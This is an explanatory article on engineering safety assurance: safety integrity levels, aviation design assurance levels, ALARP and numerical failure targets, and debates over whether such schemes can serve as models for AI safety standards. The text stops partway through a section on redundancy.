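# Assurance levels and numerical safety targets as models for AI safety

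## What are assurance levels and numerical safety targets?

Safety engineers use assurance levels and numerical safety targets to match the care they take over a system to the harm it could do. An assurance level is a grade based on how bad the consequences of a failure would be. The higher the grade, the more design work, analysis, testing and independent checking the developer must do. A numerical safety target is a maximum frequency for a harmful event. Aviation regulators, for instance, look for a rate of about one in a billion flight hours for each kind of failure that could bring down an airliner. Makers of aircraft, cars and nuclear power stations have used one or both methods for decades. Companies that build advanced AI have more recently adopted their own graded levels, and people now cite the older schemes when debating how strict AI standards should be.

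### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. The first example in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its new staff, is water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. Everyday speech tends to blur likelihood and severity. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives the example of people watching a steeplechaser approach a high fence, who call the jump risky because a fall would be nasty, whatever they think of the odds.

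That account grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on "tolerable" levels of risk, a new use of the word. HSE defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people will take more or less as it is.

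HSE then set an upper threshold, above which a risk cannot be justified in ordinary circumstances, and a lower one, below which the risk is too small to be worth further spending. It based the figures largely on risks that people already ran. For workers, the upper threshold was a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000, the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. For members of the public near a large industrial plant, it was 1 in 10,000, close to the average chance of dying in a traffic accident, and HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. The lower threshold was about 1 in a million, roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

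These figures all concern one person's chance of death. An accident that kills thousands also destroys land and industrial plant and disrupts public life. HSE used the term "societal risk" for all of this harm, weighed with its probability. In principle, one could put a price on every part of the harm and add up the total. HSE thought such a sum would depend on many unsettled assumptions, so it instead made comparisons with other disasters that society had already decided to guard against, such as a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier. The barrier's designers had to keep the yearly chance of that below 1 in 1,000.

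Between the two lines, British law also requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and its usual interpretation comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of a precaution, and may leave the precaution out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP can therefore require a precaution whose cost exceeds its benefit, and the larger the risk, the greater the excess it can require. According to HSE, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly isn't.

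ALARP leaves some risk in place, and HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything the law requires. Inspectors mostly judge a case by comparing it with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no good practice to compare with, the company must follow whatever practice does apply and argue the rest from first principles. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

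### Random and systematic failure

A random failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, as when a light bulb burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular bulb will fail, but a manufacturer that has run ten thousand bulbs of the same type can predict how many will fail in the first thousand hours. Because similar parts wear in similar ways, an engineer can look up the failure rate in the records.

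If a digital clock's programmer forgot about leap years, every copy of the clock will show the wrong date on 29 February, and replacing one with another of the same model won't help. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design or software and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists particular combinations of inputs, environmental conditions, bad sensor readings, operators' data-entry errors and poor interface design among the possible triggers.

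The clock's fault has no failure rate of its own. The clock always fails on some dates and never on others, so the frequency depends entirely on how often the bad dates occur, and an engineer who knew those dates would fix the program. Records of other clocks are little help, since their programmers made different mistakes. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, makes the same distinction between random and systematic failures. Its definitions, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, state that equipment with many components fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times", whereas systematic failures by their nature cannot be predicted accurately. The distinction is not perfectly clear. Morgan (2018), replying in the same thread, found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of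 stray photons that corrupt a bit in a computer's memory.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A second identical pump protects a plant if the first breaks down at random, but a second copy of a faulty program does not help, because both copies fail at the same moment. Engineers can instead have a different team write the second version independently, which works well for simple devices. For complex tasks, HSE expected only a modest gain, because experiments had found that programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes.

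Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes how this affected safety engineering. Engineers had been used to calculating a system's reliability by adding up the random failure rates of its parts. Once software took over safety functions, this calculation left out the most important failures. Testing could not fill the gap, because it would take impracticably long to establish high confidence in a very low failure rate. Grades of rigor were largely a response to this problem.

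### How a target differs from a level

A numerical safety target limits how often harm may occur, while an assurance level sets how much work the developer must do. HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year is a target, and it does not specify how a plant's owner should meet it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the levels in DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software. The guidelines contain 66 objectives, such as reviewing and testing the software, producing documents, and tracing each requirement through to the code. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must satisfy all 66 objectives. Level B software must satisfy 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. The objectives concern the correctness of the software, and none of them is a failure rate.

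People confuse the two because standards often print them side by side. For example, each of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 comes with a band of dangerous-failure rates and a set of development methods. A supplier who says "this system is SIL 2" might mean that the developers used the methods for SIL 2, or that someone has estimated a failure rate within the SIL 2 band. Redmill found suppliers making the claim based only on an estimate, and he warned that optimistic estimates could put unsuitable equipment into dangerous places.

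The severity of a possible failure determines the assurance level, the level determines the methods developers must use, and the hope is that those methods will achieve a target failure rate. The 1994 guidelines of the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, a British body, are a simple example. An analyst rates how badly the worst failure of a piece of car software would affect the driver's control of the vehicle, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". If the rating is "uncontrollable", the software belongs to integrity level 4, the highest, and the developers must use the most rigorous methods. The hoped-for failure rate is then "extremely improbable". The guidelines give no number for that phrase because nobody can measure very low software failure rates with confidence.

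Standards assign levels from different starting points. IEC 61508 bases the level on how much a safety function must reduce the risk, so both likelihood and severity count from the start. Defence Standard 00-56, the British military standard that Redmill examined, also uses both, but under different rules.

The doubtful link is the last one, from methods to failure rate. Good methods, however carefully a team follows them, do not necessarily produce the failure rate that the level stands for, and Redmill adds that even if they did, nobody could normally prove it. He cites a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, against concluding that a system has a certain level of safety because the customer required that level and the developers followed the process for it. Evidence that they followed the process raises confidence in the product, but it is usually not enough to show that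 the failure rate meets the requirement.

Rushby calls the same gap a conundrum. Regulators tolerate different failure rates for different severities, yet the higher levels of DO-178B only ask for more evidence that the software is correct, and it isn't obvious why that should mean fewer failures per hour. He favours an answer that Littlewood, Strigini and others had developed, in which the extra work raises the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault. The chance that the software fails is then no greater than the chance that it contains such a fault, multiplied by the chance that it fails if it contains one. This explains in principle how more evidence of correctness can be linked to a lower failure rate. Someone must still put numbers on both factors, and estimating the chance of a fault requires judging how much the required work achieves.

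Levels are also hard to reconcile with ALARP. A developer needs to know the level at the start of a project, because it determines how the work proceeds. But engineers can work out what is reasonably practicable only during design, when they can compare the options and their costs. Redmill saw a danger that choosing a level early would in effect decide what risk was tolerable before anyone had made the comparison that the law requires.

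### The safety case

A third approach is to ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. A safety case may use numerical targets and assurance levels as evidence, but its writer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, which an assurance level leaves unstated.

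Rushby thinks safety cases and standards differ less than they seem to. The committee that writes a standard has presumably argued about which evidence would show that a whole class of systems is safe, and in that sense has built a generic safety case without writing the argument down. Standards draw on a lot of experience, and they suit an industry like aviation, where products resemble one another and change slowly. But an unusual system can satisfy every clause and still have a danger that the committee never considered. A safety case can fit a particular system much more closely, but its quality depends heavily on the people who write and review it. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

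Critics within the field call this kind of failure "paper safety", meaning a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see a risk of it in AI, where developers have tended to present safety cases as arguments about a finished model. They think developers should start the case before development and continue it until the system goes out of use. They compare developers' graded schemes, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, with safety integrity levels, and note that the AI schemes rest on voluntary commitments, while safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards.

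### The dispute over alignment standards

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that alignment needs what computer-security specialists call a security mindset. An engineer with this mindset wants a design whose safety follows from a short argument with few assumptions, whereas one with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one by one. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that computer security is a good model for machine learning. Another criticism is that nobody could build a large learned system to such a standard, so insisting on it amounts to forbidding the technology.

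Engineering practice seems to help the critics here. Engineers set graded requirements and put dangerous systems into service without proof that nothing can go wrong. Even rules that sound absolute have limits. Operators of major-hazard sites in Britain must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, but the regulator, HSE, treats that duty as equivalent to ALARP in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Feakins and colleagues, writing about safety cases rather than the security mindset, apply ALARP to AI. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and a risk assessment that multiplies severity by probability would break down. In their view, ALARP eases this difficulty because whoever owns the risk could still decide to deploy once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

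The same schemes also allow an opposite reading. Their requirements get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, so an AI system that could cause a catastrophe would belong in the top grade, where the requirements come closest to what Yudkowsky wants. American aviation rules require more severe failures to be less probable, and they require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. ALARP allows costs to be weighed only once a risk is below the upper line. For the more serious risks, HSE held that employers must meet a basic standard even if doing so put them out of business. On this reading, a developer who cannot show that the risk is below the line cannot claim the leniency that engineers allow for risks below it.

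Even the strictest grade in each of these schemes is a list of things that engineers know how to do. DO-178B's 66 objectives are demanding, but companies routinely meet them. Feakins and colleagues write that one of the most significant challenges for safety cases in advanced AI is the lack of any comparable standards from which a developer could derive specific safety requirements.

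## How do safety integrity levels work, and have systems met them?

Makers of industrial safety equipment can derive specific requirements from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The current edition, IEC (2010), is also a basis for standards in particular industries. It covers safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. An analyst estimates how dangerous the plant would be without the function, then compares that with the risk the owner is allowed to run to work out how reliable the function must be. The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for that reliability.

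### From risk to level

IEC 61508 attaches two failure bands to each level.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions that the plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The right-hand column is for functions that the plant needs more often or that work continuously. The figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because, as Redmill explains, a year has roughly 10,000 hours. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, translates SIL 2 as fewer than one failure in 100 demands or, for a continuous function, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 years. Its typical examples are process shutdowns for SIL 1 and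 2, the isolation of oil wells for SIL 3, and railway signalling for SIL 4.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the owner will accept at most one explosion from this cause in 50,000 years, or 2×10⁻⁵ a year. The reactor explodes only if the pressure rises and the shutdown fails, so the yearly rate of explosions is 0.1 multiplied by the chance that the shutdown fails. That chance can be at most 2×10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 demands, which falls in the SIL 3 band. If the pressure rose every year instead, the shutdown could fail at most once in 50,000 demands, and the owner would need SIL 4.

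This multiplication works only if the pressure rise and the failed shutdown have separate causes. A power cut that stopped the cooling pumps and disabled the shutdown would make the real risk much higher than the calculated one. Redmill wants a very strong argument for independence before anyone relies on such a calculation.

Carmakers choose the level differently, using the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) in the standard ISO 26262, which run from A to D, the strictest. The analyst imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rates its severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often cars are in that situation) and controllability (how easily the driver could prevent the harm). Total brake failure at motorway speed could kill, drivers spend a lot of time on motorways, and few of them could stop safely, so it is rated D. A fault that matters only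 in a rare situation, or that almost any driver could handle, gets a lower level. The 1994 guidelines for car software used controllability alone.

### Calculations for hardware, methods for software

Once the analyst has chosen a SIL, engineers can calculate whether the hardware meets it. *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs* (Borres, 2026) gives an example from the chip maker Analog Devices, a voltage regulator with an expected 7.15 failures per billion hours. In 29% of those failures, the voltage drops to about zero and the equipment goes into its safe state. Another 25% have no effect. In the remaining 46%, the voltage leaves its proper range and disables the safety function, though a monitoring circuit catches 60% of the cases where the voltage goes too high. That leaves about 1.7 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours.

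The analyst repeats this for every part, adds up the results and checks the total against the band for the required SIL. The standard also restricts how engineers may arrange the hardware. For instance, a designer might have to fit three pressure sensors and trigger the shutdown when any two agree, so that one broken sensor cannot disable the shutdown.

For software, Part 3 of the standard replaces such a calculation with tables of techniques that are "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each SIL. These techniques include coding rules, tests of each module, static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal proof. Similar checklists guard against mistakes in specification, installation and maintenance. According to Redmill, even SIL 1 requires documented development processes, thorough testing and an independent assessment, and each higher level adds to these. A system qualifies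 for a SIL only if its hardware, software and general precautions all reach that level.

Lundteigen and Rausand use separate terms for the SIL at different stages of a system's life. The required SIL comes from the risk analysis, the claimed SIL from design work, analysis and tests before installation, and the achieved SIL from operating experience. The main dispute about SILs is whether the claimed level reliably predicts the achieved one.

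### Do the methods deliver the failure rates?

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, explains how the SIL label came to have two meanings. In HSE's original guidelines for programmable electronics, a level described how well a function had to avoid systematic failures and identified a suitable set of development methods. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels, which implied that the methods for each level would achieve that rate. Bishop found no technical basis for that implication.

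Redmill likewise calls the choice of methods a value judgement. Short's *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019) describes the link between methods and SILs in the railway standards as the opinion of the experts who wrote them, which the industry then endorsed. The rail software standard, EN 50128, prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the failure rates in the two bands differ by a factor of ten. If those methods achieve SIL 4, all SIL 3 software should achieve it too.

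Bishop proposed a way of connecting faults to failure rates. Suppose a program contains N dangerous faults, a team tests it for T hours under realistic conditions, and the team repairs each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures will almost certainly show up during the test. A fault that causes extremely rare failures may survive, but it does little harm afterwards. The worst faults lie in between and cause about one failure every T hours. This reasoning puts a ceiling on the failure rate after the test:

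failure rate ≤ N ÷ (2.718 × T)

With 10,000 hours of testing, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows an average of 0.27 dangerous faults per program, so roughly three programs in four would have to contain none. For SIL 4, only about 3 programs in 10,000 could contain one.

Bishop then applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. With a final test of 1,060 hours, the formula gives a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst-case figure was probably too pessimistic. But even a generous assumption that Bishop called unjustifiable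 gave only 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose, because other protections limited the effects of a dangerous failure.

This evidence comes from only one program, though Bishop considered its fault data fairly typical of SIL 1 projects. He also objected more generally that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. Good commercial practice leaves about three faults per thousand lines, so the same methods might leave three faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in a program of a million. He estimated that the same SIL 1 process would have met its target on a program of 10,000 lines. A list of methods that ignores program size therefore cannot correspond to a single failure rate.

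Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, wanted to abandon SILs. He considered even the SIL 1 failure rate for continuous operation too low to confirm by testing, and he thought engineers given an impossible target would concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of making the product safer. He also doubted that anyone knew enough about development methods to distinguish four levels. His evidence included German and Mooney's analysis of avionics code, which found no significant difference in defect rates between Levels A and B of DO-178B. This is a weak test of levels in general, since DO-178B requires almost the same work at both.

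The choice of programming language mattered more in the same analysis. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for automatic checking, had one in 250. Thomas pointed to several projects in which better methods had reduced both defects and costs, and concluded that developers should use such methods on every safety system. Instead of levels, he wanted developers to produce an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid tests. If they offered anything weaker, they would have to say so, get the main stakeholders to agree, and settle in advance who would be liable for an accident.

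Some problems arise because people use the SIL label where it doesn't apply. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump", because whether a pump is safe depends on the system around it. A high SIL may also concern the wrong property. He describes an air traffic control system that crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restore. Controllers needed the system to recover quickly, whereas a SIL concerns how rarely a system fails.

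### What defenders say

Lundteigen and Rausand say engineers need SILs as well as a specified failure rate because a calculated rate mainly covers hardware, so a supplier could meet it with badly written software. The rules that come with a SIL also make the supplier guard against mistakes in programming, specification, installation and maintenance. Lundteigen and Rausand say these rules make the effect of such mistakes negligible, which Bishop and Thomas doubt.

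Redmill criticized SILs but did not propose dropping them. A level gives designers a constraint from the start, and he thought its failure rates could help different industries understand one another. He considered SILs convenient but not essential, since an engineer could choose methods directly from the required failure rate. Bishop thought the steep increase in rigor between levels was partly justified. By his formula, each step up requires a tenfold reduction in dangerous faults, which developers cannot expect to achieve with the methods they already use.

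*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) offers a different defence of rigorous methods, arguing that it is usually a mistake to give software a failure rate at all. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The program works 65,535 times in a row, then the counter overflows and the next run fails. Its record of success would have misled anyone who treated each run as an independent trial. They prefer the practice in aviation, where DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate. They argue that nearly thirty years of airline service have shown aviation's methods to be sufficient. Their argument supports careful development but not the failure rates that IEC 61508 lists beside its levels.

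### The record on the railways

Railways are a good source of evidence because they have tens of thousands of items claimed to meet SIL 4, some of them decades old. Short accepted that nobody can predict the rate of systematic failures, but he argued that one can measure it afterwards. Until someone discovers a design fault, the failures it causes look random to operators, who can count them like any others.

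He first estimated how long the equipment had been running. Most of it was interlockings, which stop signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. The rest was on-board equipment for the European train control system.

| Equipment | Number of units | Equipment-hours |
|---|---|---|
| On-board train control | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3.0×10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | about 750 by 2007 | 1.5×10⁸ |
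| Westrace interlockings | about 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5×10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014 | 0.6×10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5×10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1×10⁸ |

These figures are rough. Short took most of the numbers from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that installations had grown steadily. He counted only a third of the possible hours for trains, since trains do not run all day and the published figures covered vehicles under contract. He left out interlockings that customers had installed after the date of his source. Some of the interlockings he included are older than the SIL standards, but he counted them because he thought the standards only recorded existing good practice.

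Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment, and he was confident that the public would have heard of one. Since zero accidents in 7.1×10⁸ equipment-hours does not mean that the accident rate is zero, he followed a common convention and calculated the rate as if one accident had happened. This gives about 1.4×10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment-hour, which he treated as a reasonable upper limit.

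This limit is fairly weak. If accidents happened at that rate, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 7.1×10⁸ hours, so the record excludes higher rates with only about 63% confidence. Bishop states the same confidence for the 3,000 hours in his example. At 95% confidence, the limit is three times higher, about 4.2×10⁻⁹ per hour.

The SIL bands, however, limit dangerous failures, most of which do not lead to an accident. Short found almost no published data on dangerous failures. European Union figures showed just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, apparently covering all types of equipment. Short had heard first-hand accounts of two or three in electronic systems, one during tests before the equipment entered service. Others may have gone unnoticed, since a signal can wrongly show green when nobody is there to see it.

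Short therefore estimated the ratio of dangerous failures to accidents from cases in which a driver passes a red signal. From 1992 to 2001, this happened in Britain just over 200 times a year in circumstances that could have caused an accident. There were four accidents in total, or about one for every 500 cases. A signalling failure is similar because it also lets a train move when it should not, and a collision is often avoided for the same reasons, such as no other train being nearby. Short thought the true ratio for signalling failures might be anywhere from 100 to 1,000. He rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour and multiplied it by this range, which gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the SIL 2 band. Using the 95% confidence limit instead would raise the top of the range to about 4×10⁻⁶, which is in the SIL 1 band.

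Short expected his readers to find this result an anticlimax. Because there were no accidents to count, the result depends entirely on the number of hours and the assumed ratio, so it does not mean that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2 equipment. If Short had found records of twice as many accident-free hours, the failure rate he calculated would have halved without any change in the equipment.

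Short then estimated what fuller records might show. He assumed they would double the interlocking hours, and that each interlocking had 25 trackside control units and 25 axle counters, which detect trains by counting their wheels. This brings the total to about 4.2×10¹⁰ hours, some 60 times the documented figure. With the ratio of 500, the failure rate falls to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Trackside units and axle counters account for about 97% of the estimated total, and Short had no data on how many of them there were. He called the result a conjecture that needed more data.

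Even perfect records would be better evidence about the average product than about any one product. Every copy of an interlocking shares the same design faults, so an old model's good record is weak evidence for a new one. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, suggests that a developer would need 3×10⁹ hours without failure, at 95% confidence, to justify using existing software for SIL 4 in continuous operation. Short's total for all products is less than a quarter of that, and he could show only that the hours were free of accidents, not of failures. By contrast, when hardware makers cite field experience as one of their recommended methods, the most demanding option requires 10 million hours, according to Borres.

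The railway evidence is therefore consistent both with SIL 4 methods working as intended and with a failure rate a hundred times too high. Short could cite few similar studies. One, Shooman's 1996 analysis of American aviation databases, suggested that some critical software had failed less than once in 10 million hours.

### The new edition and AI

IEC is about to replace the 2010 edition. National committees voted on a draft of the software part between February and May 2025, according to the cover of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Voting on the final text of the general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

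Some of the changes address the confusion over the label. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the developer's achieved "systematic capability", the grade of protection against systematic failures. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the draft ties software methods to the required systematic capability. Bishop had asked for a separate term of this kind in 2005. The draft of the general part, described in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, also rules out assigning a final SIL to just one part of a safety function, which would make it harder for a supplier to justify advertising a pump as SIL 3. Clearer terms do not provide the missing evidence that the methods achieve the failure rates.

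The 2025 draft also divides AI software into three classes, broadly by how well existing safety methods can handle it. The general part applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The general part's scope does not mention class III, but a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A company could therefore have a SIL for a processor but not for the neural network running on it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still unfinished in 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed that April.

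The car industry already has a separate standard for AI, ISO 8800, published in late 2024. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 assumes software always produces the same output from the same input and that engineers can work out how it might fail. A model that recognises pedestrians depends on its training data and may fail in situations nobody anticipated. ISO 8800 therefore adds requirements for data quality and for defining the conditions in which the model may operate. Developers must also show that the model behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. Such tests can reveal common failures, but confirming a SIL 4 failure rate with them would take the same billions of hours that Short could not find for railway signals.

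## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion-hours target come from?

The SIL 4 band for continuous operation ends at 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Aviation uses the same figure as its limit for each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a state of an airliner's systems that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, according to *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), the current advisory circular on the subject from the US aircraft certifier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

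### From Concorde's accident budget to 10⁻⁹

British regulators began with the accident record. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The regulators roughly estimated that 10% of these came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to causes such as weather or pilots' mistakes. They wanted Concorde to do no worse, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together could have a probability of at most:

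10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

To check that total, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. In the general British airworthiness requirements that followed, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one an equal share:

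10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since. Only the accident rate came from data, and the regulators rounded it to a power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate. The hundred conditions and the equal shares were conventions that made the work manageable. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at its limit, would meet every individual target but reach three times the total allowance.

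Rushby derives the target differently, starting from the idea that a catastrophic failure should never happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. Suppose airlines fly 100 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition needs a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour to keep the expected number of catastrophic failures down to one.

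Those assumptions are out of date, since manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and airlines fly each aircraft for more hours. With 5,000 aircraft on the same schedule, the type would fly about 5×10⁸ hours, and a hundred failure conditions, each at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would cause about 50 catastrophes. Keeping the expected total at one would require a limit of 2×10⁻¹¹ per hour.

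The FAA justifies the old number by arguing that airliners built under the numerical guidance and the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service. It also states that the figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A manufacturer who calculates 10⁻⁹ for some failure has not shown compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The severity scale and the single-failure rule

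The FAA's full scale has five grades of severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
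| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The legal requirement uses the words in the third column, and the numbers help interpret them. "Extremely remote", for example, means a failure may happen a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of a type. The numbers are deliberately loose because data on component failures are rarely precise. At the two strictest grades, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, so it could accept a calculated 3×10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition.

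For failures that are dangerous only during a particular phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit to each flight as if the flight lasted one hour. Otherwise, the manufacturer of a long-haul aircraft could make such a failure look rarer by averaging its probability over ten hours of cruising.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, even a valve with a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. For this reason, the Concorde standard had no number for individual catastrophic conditions, and when British regulators later introduced 10⁻⁹, they did not apply it to single failures, so it mainly governs combinations of failures.

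The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Two hydraulic pumps that share a power supply could both stop if the supply fails, so the second pump does not satisfy the rule. The FAA will disregard a single failure only if it is so implausible that experienced engineers would agree it won't happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure meets this standard.

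### What the design assurance levels require

Aviation deals with mistakes in design and software through design assurance levels (DALs). Early in a project, engineers do a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways each function could fail and grading the effects on the scale above. They can often do this without understanding the software in detail. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but the system can fail only by giving false alerts, giving misleading information, or no longer making predictions.

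The worst effect a failure could have determines the assurance level. The current software guidelines, DO-178C, appeared in 2012 and slightly changed the numbers of objectives from those in DO-178B.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
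| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

"Independence" means that someone other than an item's developer must check it. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent check for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. For example, a program might deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. At Level C, a single test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the instruction to deploy. At Level B, the developers also need a test in which the reversers stay closed. At Level A, they must show that each condition affects the result by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage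 (MC/DC). That takes at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with the aircraft in the air, and one with reverse thrust not selected.

Rushby points out that MC/DC makes testing thorough and also forces developers to write detailed requirements. Developers must derive the tests from the written requirements and then measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements describe nearly every branch in the program. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might otherwise run unexpectedly in flight.

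The FAA certifies whole aircraft and engines rather than software by itself, because regulators have learned from experience that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. A supplier can develop a program to Level A, but whether that is the right level depends on the aircraft that uses the program.

### How redundancy lowers a level

An airliner's elevators, the surfaces that pitch its nose up and down, might take commands from a primary computer, with a backup that takes over if the primary stops. Losing both computers would be catastrophic.

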